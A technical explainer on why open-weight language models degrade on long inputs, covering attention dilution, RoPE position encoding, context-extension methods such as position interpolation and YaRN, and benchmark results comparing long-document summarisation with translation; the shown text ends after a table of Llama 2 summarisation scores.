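# Why open-weight language models lose accuracy on long inputs, and how summarisation and translation differ

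## What a long input asks of a language model

Open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually do worse as their input grows. Two models with about the same number of parameters can fail at very different lengths, and a single model often fails to translate texts much shorter than those it can still summarise. *M4LE* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for long inputs, found that when inputs grew from about 1,000 to about 4,000 words, Llama 2 7B Chat kept 59% of its score on summarising scientific papers but only 9% on translating English film subtitles into Chinese.

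A model's size does not predict the input length at which it fails. Six of the models in that benchmark have six or seven billion parameters. At 1,000 words, their average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.43, on a scale where 0.50 matches GPT-3.5 Turbo on short inputs. At 8,000 words, they ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. Those models date from 2023, but *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still describes whole-document translation as prone to repeated phrases and to quality that declines as the text gets longer.

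### Tokens, training and the context window

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation* (Peng, Bawden and Yvon, 2024) uses TED talks as test material. Their average sentence has 23 tokens, and the average talk has about 2,260. Model families split text by different rules, so 512 tokens may cover more text for one model than for another.

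The model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text, so it has to process its own output as well as the input. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model is built or advertised to handle, therefore covers both. Many models also have a separate and much lower limit on output. Qwen2.5 can take in 131,072 tokens and generate up to 8,192, according to *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Models can reach higher output limits too. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of matching classical texts to their translations, reports that a single request used up an allowance of 65,536 output tokens on a task that required reproducing the whole English text.

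Developers first train a model only to predict the next token of ordinary text. The resulting base model continues whatever it receives, so it may not answer a question. Further training on requests and suitable answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model, a category that includes "chat" versions. Because a base model asked for a short answer may produce a long passage, *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, includes two worked examples in most of its prompts.

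Later training can also use a narrower range of text lengths than the original training did. TowerBase 7B, a translation model, is Llama 2 trained further on mostly isolated sentences. Peng and colleagues think this further training hurt its handling of long texts, even though its context window stayed the same size.

### Attention, and why position has to be added

Inside the model every token is a list of numbers. To relate tokens to one another the model uses attention, which works in four steps:

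1. From each token's list the model computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, its own included. Each comparison gives one number, the score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the information that the current token receives from the text before it.

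For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the weight on token $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model does this many times in parallel in every layer before it predicts the next token.

Length matters because every additional token adds to the denominator. Suppose one token matters and scores 5, while all the others score 0. That token gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens, 13% among 1,000, and less than 2% among 8,000. To keep its 60% among 8,000 tokens, it would need a score of about 9.4. Models do learn to produce such sharp differences, but each added token makes it harder to keep the weight on the one that matters. The number of pairs to compare also grows, from about half a million for 1,000 tokens to 32 million for 8,000.

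None of these steps depends on word order. Comparing a query with a key gives the same result whether the two tokens are neighbours or 3,000 tokens apart, so attention alone would have trouble telling "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A position encoding adds the missing information about order. Some models number the positions in the text, and others, including most recent open-weight ones, encode the distance between tokens with rotary position embedding (RoPE). The RoPE formula becomes important when LLaMA has to run beyond its 2,048-token window.

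Whatever the method, the model has to learn what the positions mean from examples, and early positions appear in more examples than late ones. Peng and colleagues note that every training text has a first position, while perhaps only one text reaches the last position of the longest. A model may therefore have seen position 50 many times in training, position 3,900 rarely, and position 5,000 never.

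### Compressing a text and reproducing it

A summary turns a long input into a short output, whereas a translation has to cover every sentence, in order, and comes out about as long as the original. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for the models that the organisers of this yearly translation contest ran themselves. Llama 3.1 8B took in 3.3 million tokens and produced 3.1 million. GPT-4.1 took in 2.0 million and produced 3.5 million.

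A translation is roughly as long as its source, so the two together take up about twice as much of the window as the source alone. With a window of 4,096 tokens and an article of 3,000, a 300-token summary fits easily. A full translation would bring the total to about 6,000 tokens, and the model would reach the end of its window a little over a third of the way through the translation. Comparing the two tasks "at 3,000 tokens" therefore compares a model working within its window with one that has to go well past it.

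Translation is harder in other ways too. The model has to put nearly all its attention on the source sentence it is translating, and shift that attention steadily through the document as the number of other tokens grows. Missing a paragraph is clearly an error in translation, whereas a summary can still be decent without it. Mistakes also compound, because in training the text before each new token is correct, but in use the model builds on its own output, including any mistakes. A longer output leaves more text for a mistake to affect.

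The WMT organisers asked each model to translate whole documents, and had it translate paragraph by paragraph where it could not return a whole document with the paragraph breaks intact. GPT-4.1 managed whole documents for 97% of the data. Among open-weight models, Command R7B managed 49%, Qwen2.5 7B 36% and Llama 3.1 8B 27%. These figures overstate the effect of length, since a lost paragraph break counted as a failure and many of the documents were short. Still, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) limits its documents to about 2,048 words, partly because some models cannot generate more and partly because even strong proprietary ones leave out content when they translate very long documents.

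### Three scores that do not share a scale

Researchers mostly score summaries with ROUGE-L and translations with BLEU or COMET. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that an output shares with a human-written reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, and balances that length against the lengths of both texts. BLEU counts how many of the output's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in the reference, averages the four proportions, and lowers the result if the output is too short. Suppose the reference reads "The court rejected the appeal on Monday":

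| Output | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The court rejected the appeal | 83 | 67 |
| Judges turned down the appeal Monday | 46 | 0 |

The first output omits the day, which BLEU penalises more heavily. The second is a fair translation, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. An exact zero is rarer on longer texts, where matches are counted across many sentences. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations from the source, the output and the reference. It can credit a paraphrase like the second output.

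The same words score 83 on one scale and 67 on another, so a ROUGE-L of 20 and a BLEU of 8 do not show that the summary is better than the translation. Translation metrics also differ in scale. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang and colleagues scored the same whole-document translations out of English in several ways. Qwen2.5 7B got 25.9 on d-BLEU, which counts matches across the entire document, and 80.0 on a document version of COMET, while GPT-4.1 got 36.5 and 86.2. d-BLEU scores are not comparable with ordinary BLEU scores either, because a wider span offers more chances of a match and raises the score.

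It is fairer to divide each model's score on long inputs by its own score on short ones, using the same task and metric. The percentages for Llama 2 7B Chat were calculated this way, from ROUGE-L scores of 13.0 on long inputs and 21.9 on short ones, and BLEU scores of 0.7 and 8.3. The short-input BLEU score is already low, so the 9% is rough, but that imprecision can hardly explain the gap between the two percentages.

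ROUGE-L sometimes barely changes when a summary gets worse, and dividing a model's long-input score by its short-input score does not fix this. Yen and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with a stricter method, in which GPT-4o checks a summary against the reference claim by claim. On summaries of legal cases, as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, an early Mistral 7B Instruct kept 92% of its ROUGE-L score but only 62% of its score on the stricter check. Summarisation may therefore appear to withstand long inputs partly because the metric is lenient.

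Long translations are hard to score with COMET, which accepts at most 512 tokens each of source, output and reference. Evaluators have to split a long translation into sentences and match them to the source before COMET can score it, and they have to add a separate penalty for missing sentences. Length also affects language models used as judges. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) found that they generally mark fewer errors in a whole document than in the same text taken segment by segment.

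### A cliff, a slope, or a different behaviour

Scores fall in different ways as inputs get longer. In a cliff, the model does well up to some length and then loses most of its score within a short stretch. In a gradual slope, the score drops a little with each increase in length. In a change of behaviour, the model starts to repeat itself, stop early, or carry out a task nobody requested.

All of these appear in one experiment by Peng and colleagues. They cut English TED talks into pieces of increasing length, had two open-weight models translate the pieces into French, and rejoined the translations before scoring them. Every score therefore covers the same complete talks, whatever the length of the pieces. The models were NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 600 million parameters, and TowerBase 7B. The scores below are for the 2014 set of talks and use a form of BLEU computed for each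 talk and then averaged. The last column gives the share of TowerBase's translated pieces that contain a long repeated passage.

| Piece length (tokens, up to) | NLLB | TowerBase | TowerBase outputs with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sentence | 45.1 | 43.4 | – |
| 256 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 1% |
| 512 | 14.6 | 42.9 | 5% |
| 768 | 7.3 | 39.6 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 8.8 | 38.5 | 30% |
| 1,600 | – | 33.3 | 45% |
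| 2,048 | – | 24.0 | 64% |

NLLB's BLEU score falls by more than half between 256 and 512 tokens. Much of the drop comes from missing text. At 512 tokens, BLEU's penalty for short output cut the score to 44% of what it would otherwise have been, which means the translations were a little over half as long as they should have been.

TowerBase's average translation score stays level up to 512 tokens and then falls, more steeply at the end. Its outputs are still nearly the right length at 2,048 tokens, but almost two-thirds of them contain a repeated passage, so part of that length is repetition. The average can fall smoothly even when individual translations fail abruptly, if a few more documents start looping at each increase in length.

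Other changes of behaviour are easier to spot by reading the output than by scoring it. In their book-length study, Wang and colleagues found that EuroLLM 9B wrote English summaries instead of translations when given 4,000-token pieces of a Chinese novel. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system built to recover from such breakdowns, and lists responses that copy the source text, break off, or omit most of a multi-paragraph input. On a graph of scores, a model that has switched to summarising looks much like one that can no longer process the text at all, although the summarising model must have made some sense of its input.

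The shape of a curve is therefore only a hint about its cause. Peng and colleagues tested one possible cause, too little training at late positions, by training NLLB and TowerBase further on pieces of up to 1,024 tokens. When the piece lengths were spread evenly, so that late positions came up more often, NLLB scored 12.2 points higher at 1,024 tokens than when the lengths were bunched around the middle. Shifting the position numbers during training, without changing the texts, also helped NLLB but made no significant difference to TowerBase, which uses RoPE. After every variant of the extra training, TowerBase still repeated itself in about 60% of its outputs at 2,048 tokens.

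## LLaMA beyond its 2,048-token window

Late positions are rare in training, and positions past the training length never occur. LLaMA, a family of open-weight base models that Meta released in 2023, was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran it on longer texts with no other change, and its predictions became very poor.

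Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. At each step the model gives some probability $p_t$ to the token that really comes next. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

On a test set of 100 books, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7. With 4,096 tokens, LLaMA 7B's perplexity was above 1,000, which Chen and colleagues compare to an untrained model, and it stayed above 1,000 at every longer length they tried, up to 32,768.

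LLaMA fails to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer is at position 2,900, although it constantly met distances of 100 tokens in training. The tokens more than 2,048 positions back disrupt the model's use of nearer ones, rather than simply going unused, because of how RoPE encodes distance.

### From distance to angle

In LLaMA 7B, every query and every key in an attention calculation has 128 numbers. RoPE treats them as 64 pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a flat sheet. Before the model compares a query with a key, it rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs turn at different speeds. Numbering them from 0 to 63, pair $j$ turns by

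$$\theta_j = 10{,}000^{-2j/128}$$

radians per token, where a full turn is about 6.28 radians. The number 10,000 is the RoPE base. When the model compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, the rotation they share cancels out, and the attention score depends on position only through the distance between them:

$$s(m-n) = \sum_{j=0}^{63} r_j \cos\big((m-n)\,\theta_j + \varphi_j\big)$$

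Here $r_j$ is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's arrow, and $\varphi_j$ is the angle between the two before rotation. Both come from the content of the tokens. (The formula omits a constant that scales the whole sum.) Four of the 64 pairs show how widely the speeds differ:

| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens for a full turn | Rotation at distance 2,048 | At 4,096 | At 8,192 |
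|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 326 turns | 652 turns | 1,304 turns |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 3.3 turns | 6.5 turns | 13 turns |
| 48 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 117° | 235° | 469° |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,410 | 14° | 27° | 54° |

The fast pairs distinguish a token from its immediate neighbours, while the slow ones barely rotate over a whole training text. Within LLaMA's 2,048-token window, 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a full rotation. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* that the same is true of 18 pairs, or 36 of the 128 dimensions, in Llama 2's 4,096-token window.

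### How an unfamiliar angle can produce a wild score

Long distances are not a problem for the fast-rotating pairs. Pair 0 completes a turn about every six tokens, so its angle at a distance of 5,000 is one that training covered many times. But a pair that never completes a turn in training reaches a new angle with every token of distance beyond the training window. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the slowest pairs neither the sine nor the cosine of the rotation ever goes negative during training, so the model is not trained to handle negative values.

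One slow pair would do limited damage on its own. The cosine for pair 63 falls from 0.97 at distance 2,048 to 0.58 at 8,192, which only weakens its contribution to the score. Large contributions that cancel each other are more dangerous. Suppose for some query and key, pair 63 contributes 100 times its cosine and pair 62 contributes minus 100 times its own. The two pairs turn at nearly the same speed, so their sum starts at zero and reaches only about 0.9 at 2,048 tokens. Training doesn't discourage this combination because it is harmless over that range, but the sum grows to 3.6 at distance 4,096 and 12.5 at 8,192.

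Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so if one token's score rises by 12.5 and another's stays the same, the first token's weight grows by a factor of more than 200,000 relative to the second's. A single irrelevant token far back in the text could therefore receive nearly all the attention, including what would otherwise go to an answer 100 tokens away.

Chen and colleagues made the same point by fitting the RoPE formula to random points scattered over the first 2,048 distances. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but went past 8,000 outside it. Almost every random set of points gave the same result. This shows what the formula allows, but it doesn't measure LLaMA's own scores. They also found that a penalty on large coefficients kept the curve about as small outside the range as inside. A model trained with such a penalty might therefore not collapse,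 but they did not train one.

### Position interpolation

If unseen angles cause the collapse, keeping every angle within the trained range should prevent it. Position interpolation does this by dividing all position numbers by the same constant. Extending LLaMA from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens means dividing by 4, so token 8,192 gets position 2,048 and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. RoPE needs no change to handle fractional positions, because it can rotate an arrow by any angle.

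Fractional positions are also new to the model, but they lie between positions it knows, and a smooth curve is unlikely to deviate much between two known points. Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the attention score can deviate there, and it is about 600 times smaller than the corresponding limit for extrapolation. Both limits describe worst cases, so they don't show how large a typical error is. Perplexity is more direct evidence. With positions divided by 4 and no further training, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for the unchanged model. With positions divided by 8, its perplexity was 112 at 16,384 tokens.

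Neither figure is good, so they then trained the models on longer texts with the new positions. The 8,192-token version of the 7B model took 1,000 steps of 64 texts each, or about half a billion tokens, on 32 A100 GPUs. They call this amount of training negligible next to the original training. Perplexity had already fallen to 7.12 after 200 steps. For comparison, they trained another copy on longer texts for 10,000 steps without changing the positions.

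| LLaMA 7B, perplexity on books | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.20 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| Longer texts only, up to 8,192 | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 | – | – |
| Interpolation to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – | – |
| Interpolation to 32,768 | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.80 | 6.77 |

Training on longer texts stopped the explosion even with the old positions. But perplexity still rose with length, whereas the interpolated models predicted better the more text they had. The difference was sharper in a retrieval test, in which Chen and colleagues hid a five-digit number in repetitive filler. They defined a model's effective length as the greatest distance up to which it found the number at least 20% of the time, a rather lenient threshold. After 10,000 training steps, the effective length of the model with old positions had grown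 only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, while the interpolated models covered their full windows after 200 steps.

After fine-tuning to summarise government reports, the 16,384-token version of LLaMA scored 29.5 on ROUGE-L, against 31.4 and 33.8 for two versions of CoLT5, a model built for long inputs. The extended model was therefore usable for a real task, though not the best available.

Interpolation somewhat reduces accuracy on short texts. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, neighbouring tokens differ by 57° before interpolation, 14° after positions are divided by 4, and less than 4° after they are divided by 16. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA 7B scored 76.1% before the change, 73.2% when extended to 8,192 tokens and 64.7% when extended to 32,768. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the same extensions lowered the score by less than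 two points. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may depend more on exact word order. The choice of training text made no large difference across their benchmarks, though an 8,192-token version trained on a different corpus scored 75.5% on BoolQ.

### NTK-aware scaling, YaRN and a larger base

Position interpolation slows the rotation of all 64 pairs of dimensions equally, although the fast pairs already covered the full range of angles during training. Later methods slow the pairs by different amounts.

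NTK-aware scaling began as a Reddit post in June 2023. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory that the calculation doesn't use.) The method raises the RoPE base just enough to slow the slowest pair by the full extension factor. To extend LLaMA's window fourfold, it raises the base from 10,000 to about 40,900. Pair 0 keeps its speed, and the pairs in between slow down more the closer they are to the slowest pair.

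YaRN, also from 2023, sorts the pairs by the number of turns they complete within the training length. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues give the rule in *LeRoPE* (2026):

1. Pairs that complete more than 32 turns keep their speed. In LLaMA there are 17 of them.
2. Pairs that complete less than one turn slow down by the full factor, as in position interpolation. LLaMA has 23.
3. The 24 pairs in between get a mixture, with more slowing for those that complete fewer turns.
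4. The model multiplies all attention scores by a number slightly above 1, which is about 1.3 for a fourfold extension. This sharpens the weights, to offset the way attention spreads out over more tokens.

The last method simply trains the model further with a much larger base, such as 1,000,000. In LLaMA's case the four methods would slow the pairs by these factors, with the first three set for an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens:

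| Pair | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN | Base of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 48 | 4 | 2.9 | 4 | 32 |
| 63 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 93 |

NTK-aware scaling preserves local order but rotates some middle pairs beyond the range seen in training. Pair 48 turns by up to 117° in training but reaches 163° at distance 8,192 with NTK-aware scaling, whereas position interpolation and YaRN both keep it to 117°. YaRN has a drawback, at least without further training, because users usually set its scaling factor in advance for the longest text they expect. Short texts then get slowed rotations and sharpened attention that they do not need.

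A larger base lets the model handle longer inputs, but only up to a limit. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 further with a base of 1,000,000, using texts no longer than the original 4,096 tokens, and the model then handled inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. By their theory, the limit is the length at which the first pair that never completed a turn in the original training completes one with the new base, about 129,000 tokens. When they trained on texts of 16,384 tokens instead, perplexity was 7.1 at 128,000 tokens, 77 at 256,000 and 4,915 at a million.

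A smaller base also helped. With a base of 500, even the slowest pair completes a turn every 2,850 tokens, so training covers every angle of every pair. Perplexity with this base rose slowly, from 9.5 at 128,000 tokens to 51 at a million. However, at lengths the larger base can handle, the model predicts worse with the smaller one.

### Changing only the positions

All these repairs are based on the idea that unfamiliar angles cause the collapse. One can test this by changing only the positions and keeping the trained weights fixed. Interpolating LLaMA's positions without further training was a first such test, and it reduced perplexity from above 1,000 to 16. Liu and colleagues changed only the 18 slow pairs in Llama 2 7B, stopping their position numbers from rising past 4,096. Attention scores became much steadier, except in one outlying attention head, and the model handled longer texts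 better. In a separate experiment, they removed those pairs and trained the model further, after which it worked beyond 20,000 tokens.

*Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest result on a more recent model. Its method leaves the distances between nearby tokens unchanged. For tokens further away, it puts neighbouring tokens into groups that share one position number, using the smallest group size that keeps every position within the trained range. At twice the training length, each group has two tokens. Every token keeps its own key and value, so the model loses only the exact order within a distant group. The method changes nothing for texts that fit within the original window.

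They tested it on the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has an 8,192-token window, using the 13 synthetic tasks in the RULER benchmark. None of the methods below involved further training. "Dynamic NTK" is NTK-aware scaling that adjusts to the current length.

| Input tokens | Unchanged | Dynamic NTK | YaRN | Jet-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 93.2 |
| 8,192 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 63.4 | 91.4 |
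| 16,384 | 0.03 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 87.0 |
| 32,768 | 0 | 65.0 | 37.8 | 73.2 |
| 65,536 | 0 | 28.9 | 31.9 | 57.6 |
| 131,072 | 0 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 43.9 |

At 16,384 tokens, new position numbers raised the score from 0.03% to 87% without any change to the weights. The model still had nearly all the abilities these tasks required, but the unfamiliar positions had kept it from using them. The unchanged column also shows that a large base alone does not prevent this failure. Llama 3 used a base of 500,000 from the start, fifty times LLaMA's, and its score still fell to almost zero somewhere between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

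Qwen3 4B and 8B needed the exact order of nearby tokens to handle long inputs. They scored below 5% when Tang and colleagues grouped nearby tokens as well as distant ones, but 64% or more when the grouping left out the nearest few hundred to few thousand tokens.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a recent instruction-tuned model, kept most of its accuracy at twice its window of 256,000 tokens. It scored 74.7% at the full window, 67.2% at twice that length and 26.8% at four times. Jet-Long, which changes the positions, raised the scores at the two longer lengths to 72.0% and 64.0%. The gain was smaller at twice the window because the model had lost much less accuracy there.

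### Attention that spreads too thin

Even with familiar positions, Llama 3 8B fell to 43.9% at 131,072 tokens. Blurred distances may explain some of that decline, but there is evidence of a second cause. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained small 345-million-parameter models on texts of 8,192 tokens. Some used ordinary RoPE, and others used HoPE, which keeps the fast pairs and stops the slow ones from rotating. The scores are, in order, for finding one planted fact, finding the right one among several similar facts, and following a chain of variable assignments.

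| Model | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100 / 99 / 42 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RoPE, YaRN added at inference | 100 / 99 / 42 | 99 / 93 / 21 | 92 / 84 / 6 | 44 / 39 / 1 |
| HoPE | 100 / 99 / 54 | 99 / 92 / 16 | 75 / 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| HoPE, sharper attention at inference | – | 100 / 98 / 19 | 100 / 97 / 18 | 98 / 48 / 6 |

YaRN restored most of the retrieval accuracy without any retraining, and because Hu and colleagues matched its scaling factor to each text, it did no harm at 8,192 tokens. It tests the angle explanation less cleanly than Jet-Long does, because it also sharpens attention. The HoPE rows separate the two effects. Without slow rotations, the model lost almost no accuracy on either retrieval task up to 16,384 tokens, so the slow pairs explain the immediate collapse. The model still failed at greater lengths. Sharpening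 its attention without changing the positions raised its score on the harder retrieval task at 32,768 tokens from 4% to 97%.

Hu and colleagues also measured how widely the HoPE model spread its attention. At an input length of 8,192 tokens, the spread was equivalent to dividing attention equally among about 85 tokens, and at 65,536 it was equivalent to nearly 1,200. Softmax dilutes attention in this way as the number of tokens grows. Neither repair much improved variable tracking, which requires the model to connect several pieces of the text.

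The design of the attention also affects accuracy. HiLS, in which each query looks up a fixed number of chunks, scored 99, 91 and 52 on the three tasks at 512,000 tokens with HoPE, but zero at 16,384 with RoPE. Native Sparse Attention, which also has a fixed budget, kept its attention about as concentrated as HiLS did but lost accuracy early, because it seldom gave the top rank to the chunk containing the answer.

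Leaving out position encoding did not solve the problem. As training went on, a HiLS model without it improved from 82% to 89% at 8,192 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. By then its internal states showed each token's position more clearly than before, which suggests that the model had learned its own position signal and fitted it to the training length.

### One dominant frequency

In *LeRoPE*, Karypis and colleagues let models of up to 2.5 billion parameters learn each pair's rotation speed during training. One pair came to carry most of the positional information. It made a full turn in about 2.2 times the training length, or some 4,200 tokens for the largest model, which trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Removing that pair raised the model's loss eleven times as much as removing any other.

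This pair rotates roughly half a turn over the training length, and its contribution to the score stays negative or close to zero throughout. Just past the training length, the contribution turns positive, which raises the scores of distant tokens that the model has learned to score lower. Slowing only this pair was enough to prevent the explosion. It gave a perplexity of 8.97 on positions between 2,048 and 4,095, compared with 8.78 when YaRN adjusted all the pairs.

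That is direct evidence that a single pair can break a model. It does not show what breaks LLaMA, because the models that Karypis and colleagues trained with ordinary fixed speeds had no dominant pair. Their positional information was spread over several pairs, each with a much smaller effect.

### Positions that repeat

A more radical option is to avoid new positions altogether. Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, built small models in which most layers attend only to the last 256 tokens, while two layers attend to the whole text and have no position encoding. In the short-range layers, position numbers restart from zero every 256 tokens. Each restart distorts the distance between tokens on either side of it, so a second version uses only rotation speeds that complete a whole number of turns in 256 tokens. This removes the distortion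 because position 256 has the same angles as position 0.

After training on 768-token sequences, the second version had a perplexity of 7.2 at 16,000 tokens on held-out text similar to its training data. The same model had a perplexity of 62.9 with ordinary RoPE and 20.7 with YaRN. All three results were much worse on the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, but the second version's perplexity was still clearly the lowest, at 113 against 390 and 421 for the other two.

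Huo and Li attribute the improvement to the absence of unfamiliar relative angles, but this does not follow from the RoPE formula. In a layer that attends only to the latest 256 tokens, a query and a key are never more than 255 positions apart, however long the text is. Position affects the attention score only through that distance, so ordinary RoPE should not produce unfamiliar angles in these layers either. The gain probably has another source, which the experiments did not isolate. It may come from how the short-range layers affect the two layers that attend to the whole text.

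### A failure point from one rotation period

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) also make a much weaker argument based on the slow pairs. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on reading comprehension and report a score of about 0.56 on inputs of up to 40% of the model's 131,072-token window, and about 0.30 from 50% onwards. To explain the drop, they use a rotation speed of 0.0001 radians per token, which gives a full turn every 62,832 tokens, or roughly half the window. They argue that distant positions become indistinguishable past that point.

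The paper's derivation contradicts its own formula, which places the failure at 0.4 to 0.5 times the period. That is 25,000 to 31,000 tokens, or 19% to 24% of the window. The paper reports 49% because its calculation omits the multiplier.

This explanation also treats RoPE as if all its pairs rotated at the same speed. Two positions look alike only if every pair returns to the same angle at once. Pair 0 completes a turn about every six tokens, yet this doesn't make models confuse words six tokens apart. According to Liu and colleagues, pairs that complete a turn within the training length are the safe ones, so completed turns are unlikely to cause a collapse.

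The assumed speed of 0.0001 is also wrong for this model. It corresponds to a base of 10,000, but Qwen's published configuration for Qwen2.5 7B sets the base to 1,000,000. The model's slowest pair therefore takes about 5.1 million tokens to complete a full turn, nearly 39 times the window.

The drop in scores could be real, but the experiment is weak evidence for a precise threshold. The short inputs come from SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia passages, and the long ones from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts. Wang and colleagues report that the SQuAD passages average 700 characters, but also place them at 5% to 10% of the window, which would take at least 6,500 tokens. Because they left every text at its natural length, inputs at 30% and 60% of the window are different stories with different questions, which may not be equally hard.

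## Llama 2 and its relatives on both tasks, from 1,000 to 8,000 words

A model's perplexity and its ability to retrieve a hidden number are poor evidence of whether it can summarise a long paper or translate a long article. The M4LE benchmark tests both tasks, with inputs grouped into length buckets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 words. Kwan and colleagues ran 11 models from 2023 on it, including the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, each as a base model and as a chat model. Their results can therefore be used to compare summarisation with translation, and base models with chat models.

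### How the inputs reach their length

M4LE draws on 36 datasets in English and Chinese and has 200 items per bucket for each task. Most of the original texts are short, so to reach a bucket's length, Kwan and colleagues usually sampled several texts from one dataset, labelled each with an identifier, joined them, and asked about one or more of them.

Other tasks require the whole input. Their inputs are either documents that are already long enough, such as scientific papers from arXiv with the abstract as the reference summary, or related pieces joined together, such as consecutive chapters from BookSum, a collection of novels, plays and stories. Two of the translation tasks also require the whole input, one using articles from News Commentary and the other film subtitles from OpenSubtitles.

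Every prompt contains one short solved example, which gives a base model some indication of what to produce. Kwan and colleagues tested the wording of the instructions on Llama 2 7B Chat, which may have given that model a small advantage.

Each length bucket holds different documents, so not every change in score comes from length. Llama 2 7B base's score on summaries of medical papers rose from 16.7 at 1,000 words to 29.2 at 2,000, and the longer input is unlikely to have made summarising easier.

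To average tasks with different metrics, Kwan and colleagues convert each raw score $r$ of a model $M$ at length $l$ into

$$\hat{r}(M,l) = \frac{r(M,l)}{r(\text{GPT-3.5 Turbo},\,1{,}000) + r(M,l)}$$

The normalisation formula makes losses look smaller. When inputs grew from 1,000 to 4,000 words, Llama 2 7B Chat kept 59% of its raw score on scientific papers but 75% of its normalised score. The single-task results below are therefore raw scores.

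### Words, tokens and the 4k mark

The paper gives the bucket sizes in words in some places and in tokens in others, where the shortest bucket becomes "0-1000 tokens". The documentation by Kwan and colleagues gives each item's length as a number of words separated by spaces. (That is an awkward unit for Chinese, which is written without them.)

The unit of length matters because Llama 2's window is 4,096 tokens. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so if the buckets are in words, the 4,000-word bucket is about 5,300 tokens and already exceeds the window. Chinese can take up even more of the window, because Llama 2's vocabulary lacks many Chinese characters and its tokenizer splits each of those into several tokens.

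For contexts longer than 4k tokens, Kwan and colleagues ran the Llama 2 models with dynamic NTK-aware scaling, which adjusts the position encoding, and did no further training. The scores at 6,000 and 8,000 words would probably be much lower without this scaling.

It is less clear whether scaling was applied in the 4,000-word bucket, since "4k" could refer to words or tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 23.0 on summaries of WikiHow articles at 4,000 words, compared with 24.8 at 1,000. A model running well past its context window without scaling would be unlikely to score that high, which suggests that either scaling was already on or the inputs still fitted in the window.

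### Summaries

The scores below are ROUGE-L.

| Task | Model | 1,000 words | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | Llama 2 7B base | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.9 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| | Llama 2 13B base | 20.0 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | 19.2 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.3 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
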